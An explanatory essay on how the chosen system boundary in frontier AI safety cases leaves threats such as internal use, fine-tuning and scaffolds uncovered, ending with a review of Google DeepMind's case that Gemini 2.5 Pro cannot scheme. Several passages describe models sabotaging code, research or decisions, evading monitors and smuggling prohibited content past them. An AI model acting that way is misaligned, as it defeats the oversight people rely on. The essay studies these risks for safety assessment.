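# System boundaries in frontier AI safety cases and the threats they leave out

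## Frontier AI safety cases and the systems they describe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft for decades. Researchers, governments and AI companies have recently begun adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day.

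A company that has built a large language model and offers it to the public as a chatbot might write a safety case for the chatbot. The safety case might cite tests of the model, filters that block dangerous requests, and a team that investigates suspicious accounts. The company might also use the same model internally to write code, without most of those filters. A customer could pay to train a copy of the model further on the customer's own data. Another firm could build the model into an agent, a program that browses the web and runs commands with little supervision. Even if the argument for the chatbot is sound, whether it covers any of these three other uses depends on what "the system" refers to in the safety case.

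### The parts of a safety case

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, industries such as energy and transport had mostly assured safety by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a developer could follow every rule without examining the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, reviewers instead presume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise.

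*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and illustrates each with a sketch for an imaginary model.

The objectives define "safe enough". In the sketch, the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people must stay below one in ten million. The arguments are the claims that together lead to the conclusion that the objectives are met. The evidence supports those claims and includes test results, expert consultations, and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The scope gives the conditions under which the safety case holds.

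The scope consists of a specification of the system and its set-up, and a list of assumptions, which are conditions that the argument depends on but does not establish. The imaginary model has a trillion parameters and is open to anyone with a free online account. An AI assistant watches for violations of the usage policy and flags them to a member of staff. In the assumptions, the developer allows a margin for the capability that a year of better prompting and better surrounding software might add, and for some further training. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to prepare a new case.

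A safety case covers one system, whereas a company's safety framework is a policy for all its frontier models, typically with capability thresholds and a list of precautions for models that cross them. Showing that the company followed its framework is not enough for a safety case. As Buhl and colleagues point out, the developer must also explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to deploy.

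Scope was easier to define in older industries. In the traditional definition that Feakins and colleagues quote, a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A jet engine has a given application, but a chatbot has no single one because it answers questions on subjects as different as tax, chemistry and software. Buhl and colleagues therefore read "operational context" broadly, so that its key elements are who can access the model and how. This is sensible, but it makes a scope statement harder to complete. An engineer could describe the system's job, whereas an AI developer has to list every access route, meaning every way that people or programs can reach the model.

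### Four types of argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments a developer could make into four types. They list the types in the order they expect developers to rely on them as models become more capable.

1. Inability: the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored computers with plenty of processing power.
2. Control: the model might be able to cause the harm if left unrestricted, but the measures around it prevent this.
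3. Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm and will not, because it behaves as its developers intended across a wide range of circumstances.
4. Deference: AI advisers judge that the system is safe, and there is good reason to think those advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers.

"Safeguard argument" is a common name for an argument of the control type, especially when the worry is a human user with bad intentions.

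The types of argument differ in which settings they cover. An inability argument is about the model itself, so if it succeeds, it should hold in the chatbot, in the company's own offices and in the outside agent. To make one properly, a red team (a group of testers who play the attacker) first works out how someone could use an unrestricted model to cause the harm. It then designs stand-in tasks that the model would have to master along the way, and trains the model further on those tasks to see whether it can learn them. A control argument holds only where the controls are in place, so a filter on the public chatbot does not protect against misuse of a copy that runs without it. Trustworthiness arguments depend on the model behaving in use as it did in testing, and Clymer and colleagues warn that it may behave differently in a new environment.

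Inability arguments are also getting harder to make. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledged that it was less confident about a new model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Such tests are poor evidence that a stronger model lacks a dangerous skill.

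One safety case often uses different types of argument for different threats. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide assessment from February, does roughly this. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic made an inability argument, judging that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet give real help to well-resourced groups. For known kinds, it relied on safeguards: classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, vetting of users exempted from the classifiers, and protection against theft of the model. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model with noticeably weaker biology and chemistry, ran under lighter protections. For sabotage by the model itself, Anthropic combined a trustworthiness argument, based on evidence that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals, with a control argument, based on monitoring of its use inside the company. A single change to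 the system can therefore undermine one part of a case without affecting another. Removing the classifiers, for example, would take away the main support for the argument about known weapons but would not affect the argument about new ones.

### Weights, fine-tuning, scaffolds and deployment

Developers store a trained model as a file of weights, also called parameters, a very long list of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable computers can run the model. Most frontier developers keep the file private and let people use the model through a product or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and such a model has open weights. A downloaded copy does not include the filters and monitoring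 that run on the developer's servers.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, which changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Some also sell it as a service, where the customer supplies the examples and gets a private variant of the model.

Buhl and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of development, along with design, training and the addition of safeguards. This fits the developer's own fine-tuning reasonably well, but with a fine-tuning service, development continues after release and is partly done by others. Clymer and colleagues give "companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service" as an example of a claim that a developer should justify before considering the model's behaviour.

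A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or the ability to act. The agent in the opening example is a model in a scaffold. It has the same weights as the chatbot, but it can run a program, read the error message and try again, so it will finish tasks that the chatbot would fail with a single answer. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffold for any given task. They suggest either arguing that scaffolds will not improve enough to make the model dangerous, or tracking how scaffolds improve and reassessing.

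Buhl and colleagues define deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. The second half of that definition includes work that no outsider sees. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Clymer and colleagues give the automation of machine-learning research as an example. Internal deployment often comes before release. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 for its own research, model training and security before selling access to it, as it had done with its other frontier models. Sometimes no release follows. Anthropic's August assessment covers a model that it calls only Model 2, and Axios quotes the company as saying it has no current plans to release the model externally.

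OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes different precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from other systems. During internal deployment, it tests alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, and monitors the model closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by the public. A control argument would therefore rely on different controls in each setting.

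### What "the AI system" can mean

People who write about the safety of "the AI system" may have any of at least six things in mind.

1. A file of weights. Even this is less definite than it sounds, because one model name can cover several files. In its February report Anthropic gave separate alignment assessments to a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and to Claude Gov, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5.
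2. A model with its safeguards, for instance a model plus a classifier that monitors its outputs.
3. A product, such as the public chatbot, with its accounts, usage rules and human reviewers.
4. A model inside a scaffold. The scaffold may belong to another company, and Buhl and colleagues exclude firms that build products on frontier systems from their definition of a frontier AI developer.
5. A family of models. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) drew its evidence mainly from Claude Opus 4, but its authors set out conditions under which the analysis would extend to later models with similar capabilities and risks. They found that Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions.
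6. A company's whole use of its models. Anthropic describes its February report as an assessment of its activities as a whole, including the models that it runs only internally.

Clymer and colleagues use something close to the sixth meaning, which they call the AI macrosystem: a collection of models, ordinary software and people. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing how the company deploys the model. The developer splits the macrosystem into subsystems and asks what harm each could do alone, then what harm several could do by interacting. Clymer and colleagues also count a catastrophe against the macrosystem if it involves AI systems that "originate from" it, which on a natural reading includes copies the company no longer controls.

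These meanings do not nest inside one another, as the opening example shows. If the system is the file of weights, the case covers the internal use and the outside agent, because they run the same file, but not the customer's fine-tuned copy. If the system is the chatbot product, the case covers none of the three. If the system is the company's whole use of its models, the case covers the internal use, probably covers the fine-tuned copy as long as it runs on the company's servers, and may or may not cover the agent. None of these answers is wrong in itself, but a problem arises when the argument uses one meaning and the conclusion another, or when a threat falls outside the chosen meaning and nobody else has taken responsibility for it, which is a hidden coverage gap.

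### Risk reports and system cards

As of late 2026, frontier developers publish documents that fall somewhat short of full safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Two other kinds of document serve part of the same purpose. A system card accompanies the release of a model and describes, among other things, how the model did on tests of dangerous capabilities. A risk report is broader. Anthropic plans to publish one every three to six months, in which it also assesses its safeguards and security and reaches an overall judgement on each threat.

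Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the later of its two reports that year, comes close to the form of a safety case. Its section on misaligned models sets out eight numbered claims. Several fit the types that Clymer and colleagues describe: that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser kinds. Anthropic argues separately about harm from internal and external use, and explicitly claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. Claude also reviewed the assessment, which is a small step towards deference.

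Outside reviewers have started to test these documents. The evaluation organisation METR examined the February report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's main complaint was about rigour, in particular the weight that Anthropic placed on a survey of model use. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also notes that Anthropic's claims cover only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so do not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Even an assessment of a company's activities as a whole can therefore exclude its more capable models. For the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the text of the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.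 Reviewers in that position can check whether an argument is coherent, but they have little means of finding out whether the company uses its models in ways that the report leaves out.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European law in mind, sets a different system boundary from Anthropic's. Its risk processes apply to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They cover internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

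Feakins and colleagues object more basically to both the research literature and company practice. In older industries, a safety case starts with the first design decisions and stays in force until the system is retired. Writers on frontier AI have mostly focused on the point of deployment, so they count a model as safe because testers found nothing wrong with it, and give little weight to the choices made in training it. This criticism fits Clymer and colleagues, who say they focus on deployment decisions, including internal deployment, but it is less fair to OpenAI's September guidelines, which call for structured safety documentation before a frontier training run continues.

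## How the system boundary decides which threats are analysed

Safety engineers had terms for deciding what counts as "the system" long before large language models existed. Many of these terms come from Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies why complex systems have accidents.

### Systems, environments and hazards

Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a system as a set of components that act together to achieve a common goal. The system boundary separates those components from the environment, which is everything else that affects the system or is affected by it. A system is an abstraction, and Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that whoever defines the system can draw its boundaries anywhere.

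A loss is any outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as deaths, pollution or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions in the environment are bad enough. Leveson writes the relationship like this:

hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ loss

On Leveson's definition, a mountain in the flight path is part of the environment, and the hazard is an aircraft flying too close to it, although pilots often call the mountain itself a hazard. She also excludes states that the system has to be in to do its job. Being in the air is therefore not a hazard, even though an aircraft in the air could crash, because designers can't keep every aircraft on the ground and still provide air travel. The hazard in air traffic control is two aircraft being closer together than the minimum separation.

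For a chatbot, the hazard might be that the model gives a user working instructions for making a dangerous virus. Whether anyone dies depends on whether the user has a laboratory, some skill and a wish to kill people. Those conditions belong to the environment, and because the definition refers to the worst case, the analyst must assume that such a user exists. The analyst therefore cannot assume that anything placed in the environment will behave well.

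A system can be in a hazardous state or cause a loss even when nothing in it has failed. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. On the state's car ferries, the ship's motion set off the devices. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferry system stopped running until enough tow trucks arrived. Every device had worked as designed. An engineer who studied the car only on roads and in car parks would have found no problem, because the problem arose only on a ship.

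### A chemical plant with two boundaries

Leveson's main example of boundary-drawing is a chemical plant with people living nearby. If the analyst draws the boundary around the plant, the hazard is an uncontrolled release of chemicals. Whether a release hurts anybody also depends on the wind, where people live and how well the local government has prepared for an emergency. The plant's designers control none of these, so the analyst treats them as part of the environment.

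Now suppose the analyst works for the regional government and draws the boundary around the plant, the land near it and the emergency services. Leveson notes that this wider boundary increases the number of potential hazards and of actions that could prevent them, such as zoning laws, evacuation and medical treatment. Each of these actions implies a hazard that the analyst could write down.

| Condition | Boundary around the plant | Boundary around the plant, nearby land and emergency services |
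|---|---|---|
| Chemicals escape from the plant | Hazard | Hazard |
| Homes stand within reach of a release | Environment | Hazard |
| Residents have no way to leave in time | Environment | Hazard |
| Hospitals lack the means to treat the injured | Environment | Hazard |
| The wind blows towards the town | Environment | Environment |

The plant, the town and the weather are the same in both columns, but the list of hazards has grown from one to four. An analyst with the narrow boundary would look for better valves and have no reason to think about zoning. The environment can also get worse while the plant stays the same. Leveson points out that towns tend to grow towards such plants because people want to live near their jobs or the land is cheap.

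Where people were located mattered in the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) lists among the causes trailers that stood too close to a unit processing highly hazardous material. An analyst who drew the system boundary around that unit would have treated the trailers as part of the environment, like the town in Leveson's example. If the boundary enclosed the whole refinery, the trailers' position would be a hazard that the operator could remove by moving them.

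Moving the boundary can reverse the verdict on a system. *Setting a Safety Boundary* retells a case from a hospital that used an automated cabinet to dispense drugs. An emergency patient arrived just as software locks were coming back on after an upgrade. The cabinet produced a message for every medicine it held, slowed to a halt and displayed "Printer not available". Staff worked out the problem, sent runners for some of the drugs and found others in the return bins. The doctors and nurses called the system unsafe because it had nearly killed the patient, while the hospital's managers praised it because the patient had survived. They disagreed because only the managers had counted the clinicians as part of the system. Neither group had said whether the patient was part of it.

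The choice of boundary is just as open for AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic AI company that uses its own coding agents, and drew the boundary around the company. They defined six losses from the company's point of view, including loss of intellectual property and loss of control over its internal infrastructure. They assigned loss of life, and loss of human control over critical infrastructure, to society, which they treated as a larger system affected by what the company produces. Their analysis would therefore class the theft of a model as a loss of intellectual property, although for society the same theft might mean that a dangerous technology had spread beyond anyone's control. Carlucci and colleagues admit that their framing appears to understate the stakes, but they keep it because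 an analysis that mixed the two levels would be too diffuse for the company to act on. They also expect that other analysts would plausibly identify different hazards from the same documents.

### Control and responsibility

An analyst can draw the system boundary anywhere, so they need a reason to choose one place. Leveson recommends including the conditions over which the system's designers have some control, since nobody can hold them responsible for the rest. She doesn't think this is enough, and she says someone should first analyse the larger system, then pass safety requirements down to the designers of each part. For example, a hazard at a rocket launch might be cheaper to remove by changing the launch procedure than by redesigning the spacecraft, and a team that looks only at the spacecraft won't discover this.

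She also argues that the order can't be reversed, because studying the parts of a system doesn't reveal the hazards of the whole. The obvious hazard of an automatic door is that it closes on someone. In a building, the door may also trap people in a fire. On a train, it may open between stations, so the designers have to keep it shut unless it is lined up with a platform, while still letting passengers out between stations in an emergency. A language model is much like the door, since its developer may not know what other firms will build around it.

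British regulators use control as a test too. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the Health and Safety Executive's guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, requires a company that moves risk onto other workers to count the added risk, but only as far as it exercises control. UKOPA (2025), a document from Britain's pipeline operators, includes the same guidance with another example, in which a company stores less of a dangerous substance by having road tankers deliver it just in time. The site becomes safer, but people along the road bear a new risk. An analysis with its boundary at the site fence leaves out that risk, so the change looks like a pure improvement.

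By this test, a company that runs a model in its own offices would struggle to justify treating that use as part of the environment, because it decides who has access, what the model can do and whether anyone monitors it. A copy that a stranger has downloaded is a harder case because the company chose to publish the model but has very little control over it afterwards.

*Defining system scope*, a University of York guidance page on robots and autonomous systems, states that assurance, the work of justifying confidence in a system, won't consider anything outside the system definition. Responsibility for assuring anything outside it lies elsewhere. This division of labour is sensible if another organisation knows it has that responsibility, but drawing a boundary doesn't create such an organisation. The page's "Practical guidance" section contains only the words "To be determined".

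Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found little guidance on how to draw boundaries for frontier AI systems that combine parts from several vendors. They also found no standard way to list what a system depends on or who is responsible at each connection. In their view, this creates blind spots where the parts meet.

### Boundaries, assumptions, operating limits and scope statements

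Suppose the system boundary in a safety case for a public chatbot includes the model, its filters and the team that investigates suspicious accounts, but excludes users, the internet and the company's own programmers. This boundary can be a poor choice, but it can't be false, because it only records what the analyst decided to assess.

A safety case can rest on a false assumption. For example, it might assume that nobody has stolen the weights when somebody has. The argument then loses its support even though nothing inside the boundary has changed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a company, RobotCorp, that assures its own configured version of a Gemini 2.5 agent and treats the base agent, as supplied, as part of the environment. RobotCorp's case relies on the base agent without assuring it, so it needs an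 assumption about how that agent behaves.

An operating limit is a rule about how the operator may run the system, such as a top speed for a train or, for the chatbot, a ban on connecting the model to a program that can run commands. The operator can break such a rule, so the safety case needs evidence that somebody enforces it. If the company connects the chatbot to such a program anyway, the system and its boundary stay the same, but the system is running under conditions that the case doesn't cover.

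The author writes these things down in the scope statement, together with the harms and the period the case covers. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a later chapter of Leveson's book, lists environmental assumptions, hazards and system limitations as separate items in a specification. Leveson wants engineers to be able to find the assumptions easily, because accidents often happen when a change to a safe design, or to its surroundings, breaks an assumption of the original analysis.

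*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* asks authors to state separately what is inside the boundary, what is environment and what is out of scope. This is useful because the analysis still takes the environment into account. For a chemical plant, for example, the wind is part of the environment, and the analyst assumes that it may blow towards the town. If the author puts earthquakes out of scope, the analysis leaves out what an earthquake would do to the plant.

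### What happens to an excluded threat

Every safety case leaves threats out, and often for good reasons. What matters is what happens to a threat afterwards.

A developer sometimes excludes a threat because another party has agreed to handle it. For example, the developer might exclude the security of a data centre because the cloud provider has accepted responsibility for it in a contract and has its own safety case. The other party must actually have agreed. Customers who have never read the developer's document have not accepted responsibility for misuse by their staff, even if the document assigns it to them. The other party also needs the means to act, which a customer may lack if only the developer can see the model's logs.

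In other cases, someone with the authority to accept the risk does so openly, writing that the threat exists, that no argument covers it, and that the company will proceed anyway for stated reasons. Outsiders can then find the decision and dispute it. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to document any losses that they explicitly exclude, which is a start, but documenting an exclusion is not the same as accepting the risk. Someone who reads "Internal use is out of scope" learns where the analysis stopped, but not whether anyone has judged the risk of internal use to be tolerable.

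The remaining threats are left out without mention. The author may never have thought of them, or may have expected a colleague to deal with them. This produces a hidden coverage gap, which is a threat pathway (a sequence of events leading from a model to a specified harm) that no argument covers, nobody has accepted as a risk and no other party has agreed to handle. A reviewer usually can't confirm a gap from one document, because the missing argument could be in another safety case or the missing agreement in a contract. The reviewer can ask the company to produce the argument or agreement.

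An honest scope statement can still leave a risk unaddressed. If a case for the chatbot plainly excludes internal use and no other document covers it, readers would see the exclusion and naturally assume that a second case exists. They could not tell that no one had made a decision about the risk.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company will tolerate a one in 10,000 chance each year that its model contributes to a specified catastrophe. People can reach the model by five access routes, and the safety case covers two of them, both public. All the numbers are invented.

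| Access route | In the safety case? | Annual probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Yes | 0.00001 |
| Public API | Yes | 0.00002 |
| Internal use | No | 0.0002 |
| Contractor platform | No | 0.0001 |
| Fine-tuning service | No | 0.00005 |
| All five routes, summed | | 0.00038 |

The safety case's conclusion that the risk from public access is within the tolerance is correct, because the two public routes add up to 0.00003, less than a third of the tolerance. But the three excluded routes add up to 0.00035, which brings the total to 0.00038, almost four times the tolerance. The safety case covers about 8 per cent of that total.

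Adding the probabilities overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe, because two could happen in the same year. If the routes are independent, the exact figure is about 0.00037995, so the error is negligible. If they aren't, the overlap could be larger, but the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance from the riskiest route, 0.0002. That is twice the limit, so the company has exceeded its tolerance however the routes are related.

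The narrow boundary would also misdirect effort. Making the two public routes perfectly safe would reduce the total only to 0.00035, while halving the risk from internal use would reduce it to 0.00028. A team that judges its work by the safety case would count the first change as a complete success and have no way to record the second.

Small risks from several routes can also add up to more than the tolerance. If each of the five routes had a risk of 0.00009, five separate safety cases could each correctly show a risk within the tolerance of 0.0001, but the total would be 0.00045. The company has to decide whether 0.0001 is the limit for each route or for all of them together. If it is the limit for all of them, someone has to divide it among the routes, for instance by allowing each one 0.00002.

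This mistake also occurs in ordinary workplaces. HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* uses 26 case studies to contrast good and bad practice, and JOIFF's *Incident Report* includes "Only considering the risk from one activity" among the pitfalls it repeats from that document.

The sum doesn't show whether any of the excluded routes is a hidden coverage gap. If the contractor has agreed to manage its platform and the company's board has openly accepted the risk of internal use, only the fine-tuning service, the smallest of the three, would be a hidden gap. The total would still be 0.00038, because agreeing on who is responsible for a risk doesn't reduce it until that party acts.

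Older industries have limits of roughly this kind. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A reviewer cannot add a finding of "below the threshold" for the chatbot to the same finding for internal use and compare the total with a limit, so the reviewer needs another way to find what is missing.

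### A grid of threats and access routes

One way is to list the threats down the side of a page and the access routes across the top, then write in each cell the argument that covers it. Suppose that an invented company is worried about three threats: people using the model to make biological weapons, people using it for cyberattacks, and sabotage by the model itself. It offers access through a public product and a fine-tuning service, uses the model internally and gives contractors access on a separate platform. Its safety case has three arguments:

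- Filters block requests for help with biological weapons in the public product and the fine-tuning service.
- Tests show that the unmodified model can't give useful help with cyberattacks. The public product, internal staff and contractors all use the unmodified model.
- Monitoring would catch sabotage during internal use.

| Threat | Public product | Fine-tuning service | Internal use | Contractors |
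|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Filters | Filters | None | None |
| Cyberattacks | Inability | None | Inability | Inability |
| Sabotage | None | None | Monitoring | None |

Reviewers could check the arguments against a list of threats or a list of access routes and find every item covered, because all three threats and all four routes appear in at least one argument. Yet the arguments cover only 6 of the 12 cells, each of which pairs one threat with one route. Four well-placed cells would have been enough to pass both checks. Larger grids can have more gaps. With ten threats and ten routes, ten covered cells could pass both checks and leave 90 empty.

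The cells are empty because each argument has its own boundary, which may be narrower than that of the whole case. The invented company's two control arguments cover only its filters and its monitoring. Its inability argument looks broader, since Clymer and colleagues expect such an argument to hold in "any realistic setting", but the word "unmodified" excludes the fine-tuning service, where customers might train the model to be better at cyberattacks. A conclusion that "the model is safe enough on all four routes" would therefore have a wider boundary than the arguments supporting it.

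An empty cell is a hidden coverage gap only if nobody has accounted for the threat. The contractor may have agreed to run its own filters against biological misuse, and the company may have openly accepted the risk that a few vetted employees pose. But if nobody has said anything about cyberattacks with a fine-tuned model, that cell is a gap. Somebody has to make an argument even for cells where a short one may be enough, for example that a chatbot with no tools has few opportunities for sabotage.

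A full cell can also mislead. "Internal use" might include coding work that the company monitors and experiments that it doesn't. The monitoring argument would then cover the coding work but not the experiments, and the reviewer would find this out only by splitting the column in two.

### Whether a careful author would notice

An author who draws the grid, which takes an afternoon, will certainly see that six of its twelve cells are empty. Leveson offers some support for expecting a competent author to notice them. She says that no tools exist for identifying hazards, but that identifying them is usually not difficult and that most mistakes come later in the analysis. The empty cells are easier to miss when the author hasn't drawn the grid, or when different teams write the arguments about biology, cyberattacks and sabotage and each checks only its own row.

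The loss of a British military aircraft shows how a known hazard can go unexamined. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) explains that leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) says that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was among them, but BAE Systems gave the other two organisations the impression that it had finished the work.

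The Nimrod safety case shows that listing a hazard achieves little unless somebody has to decide what to do about it, and that involving three organisations doesn't guarantee that one of them will check. The people who prepared it were careless, so it can't show that careful people would miss a gap.

A better test of the objection is Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer didn't intend. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praised it as unusually explicit about its argument for a public document of its kind. Six of them spent about a day a week on it for three months, but the reviewers still couldn't tell whether it was meant to cover a person misusing a model that was also scheming. They also noted that DeepMind's wider safety framework has separate categories for misuse and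 misalignment and doesn't cover the two in combination. The reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to make a real decision or had written it as research, so it may not reflect the company's best effort at defining scope. Even so, the example shows that a threat combining two rows of the grid has no cell of its own, so an author could fill in all twelve cells without thinking of it.

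## What a scope statement must specify, tested on Google DeepMind's scheming case

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case had trouble with its scope because DeepMind hadn't listed the threats it was leaving out. A scope statement should list them. Recent work on safety cases is fairly consistent about what a scope statement should contain, and DeepMind's case is a good test because it is public and outsiders have examined it closely.

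### The entries in a scope statement

Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing and challenging safety cases. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires every claim to be a precise statement about the system and its environment, and asks authors to mark the claims that are assumptions. A claim can include a number, such as a probability of failure below one in 10,000 each time the system is called on. Every line of argument must end in evidence, an assumption or a remaining risk that the author has identified. Whoever decides to deploy the system can then justify that decision in a separate "sentencing statement".

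The claim "the model is safe" would fail this standard because nobody could work out what evidence would count against it. To make the claim precise, the author has to describe the system in its setting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends also describing how the system can change during the period the claim covers. The longest list of requirements is in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which ends with advice to developers about what a reviewer needs to know.

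Together, these works suggest six entries for a scope statement. The right-hand column gives an invented example in which a company is deciding whether one of its teams may use a coding agent.

| Entry | What the author writes down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What someone will decide on the strength of the case, and who will decide it | Whether the head of research lets the compiler team use the agent |
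| Harm | The kind of harm, how severe it must be to count, and how likely it may be | An incident costing over $50 million, with a probability below 1 in 1,000 a year |
| System | The model version, scaffold, memory, tools, filters, monitors and human reviewers | Version 4.1 in the team's own scaffold, with no memory between sessions and a monitor that reads every command |
| Environment and users | Who uses the system, for which tasks, with how much autonomy and access | 40 engineers; the agent proposes changes and a person approves them; no internet access |
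| Period | How long the case holds, and which changes end it early | Three months, or until the model or its permissions change |
| Exclusions | Which threats the case leaves out, and who deals with them | Theft of the weights, which the security team covers in its own case |

A scope statement starts with the decision the safety case supports, because that decision determines how much detail the other entries need. A three-month trial with 40 engineers needs less detail than letting the agent update software on millions of phones. The entry for exclusions should list each excluded threat and name who is responsible for it, so that a threat nobody covers doesn't go unnoticed.

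### DeepMind's two-branch argument

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model that DeepMind released that year. As the reviewers report it, the top claim is that a model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument for this has two branches:

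1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of the two abilities, because both are necessary under the first premise.

Stealth here means a model's ability to get around oversight without being noticed. Situational awareness means its ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment, for example by working out which actions a monitor records. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists three ways DeepMind expects a scheming model might do severe harm: sabotaging code, research, and the decisions of people who ask it for advice.

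DeepMind chose the level of a top human by analogy with its staff. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be about as stealthy as those employees to succeed.

For the second branch, DeepMind built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on the two stealth tests that the reviewers found most informative, which involved hiding evidence of a subversive act and getting prohibited content past a monitor. Two of the other three gave weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one, on decision sabotage, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35 and 56 per cent of the time. The models DeepMind tested also didn't reliably pass the situational-awareness tests. Nine of the eleven were variations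 on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file.

Google DeepMind has since run the tests on a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, and reported in November 2025 that the model solved three of the eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges.

### What the reviewers could not determine

The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London, and published their findings in April 2026 after about four person-months of work. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the meaning of its top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, is an inventor of Assurance 2.0, the method they applied. The team set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, a technique they took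 from Leveson to counter the bias of a case's own authors. Their findings are therefore deliberately critical, but most of those about scope are easy to check because they concern missing information.

**Harm.** DeepMind gave examples of severe harm but no definition. In a separate 2025 paper, its researchers had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and deliberately left the threshold open. They placed a self-driving car crash below it and the permanent destruction of humanity above it, and said society should decide the cases in between. The reviewers replied that until society reaches a consensus, the developer has to state what scale of harm its case covers. To continue, they set their own threshold at a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They drew on New York's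 RAISE Act and on guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority.

If a safety case doesn't state a harm threshold, readers can't tell whether it is useful to them. A robotics firm like the imaginary RobotCorp, which will tolerate losses of up to $10 million, learns very little from an argument about harms a hundred times larger.

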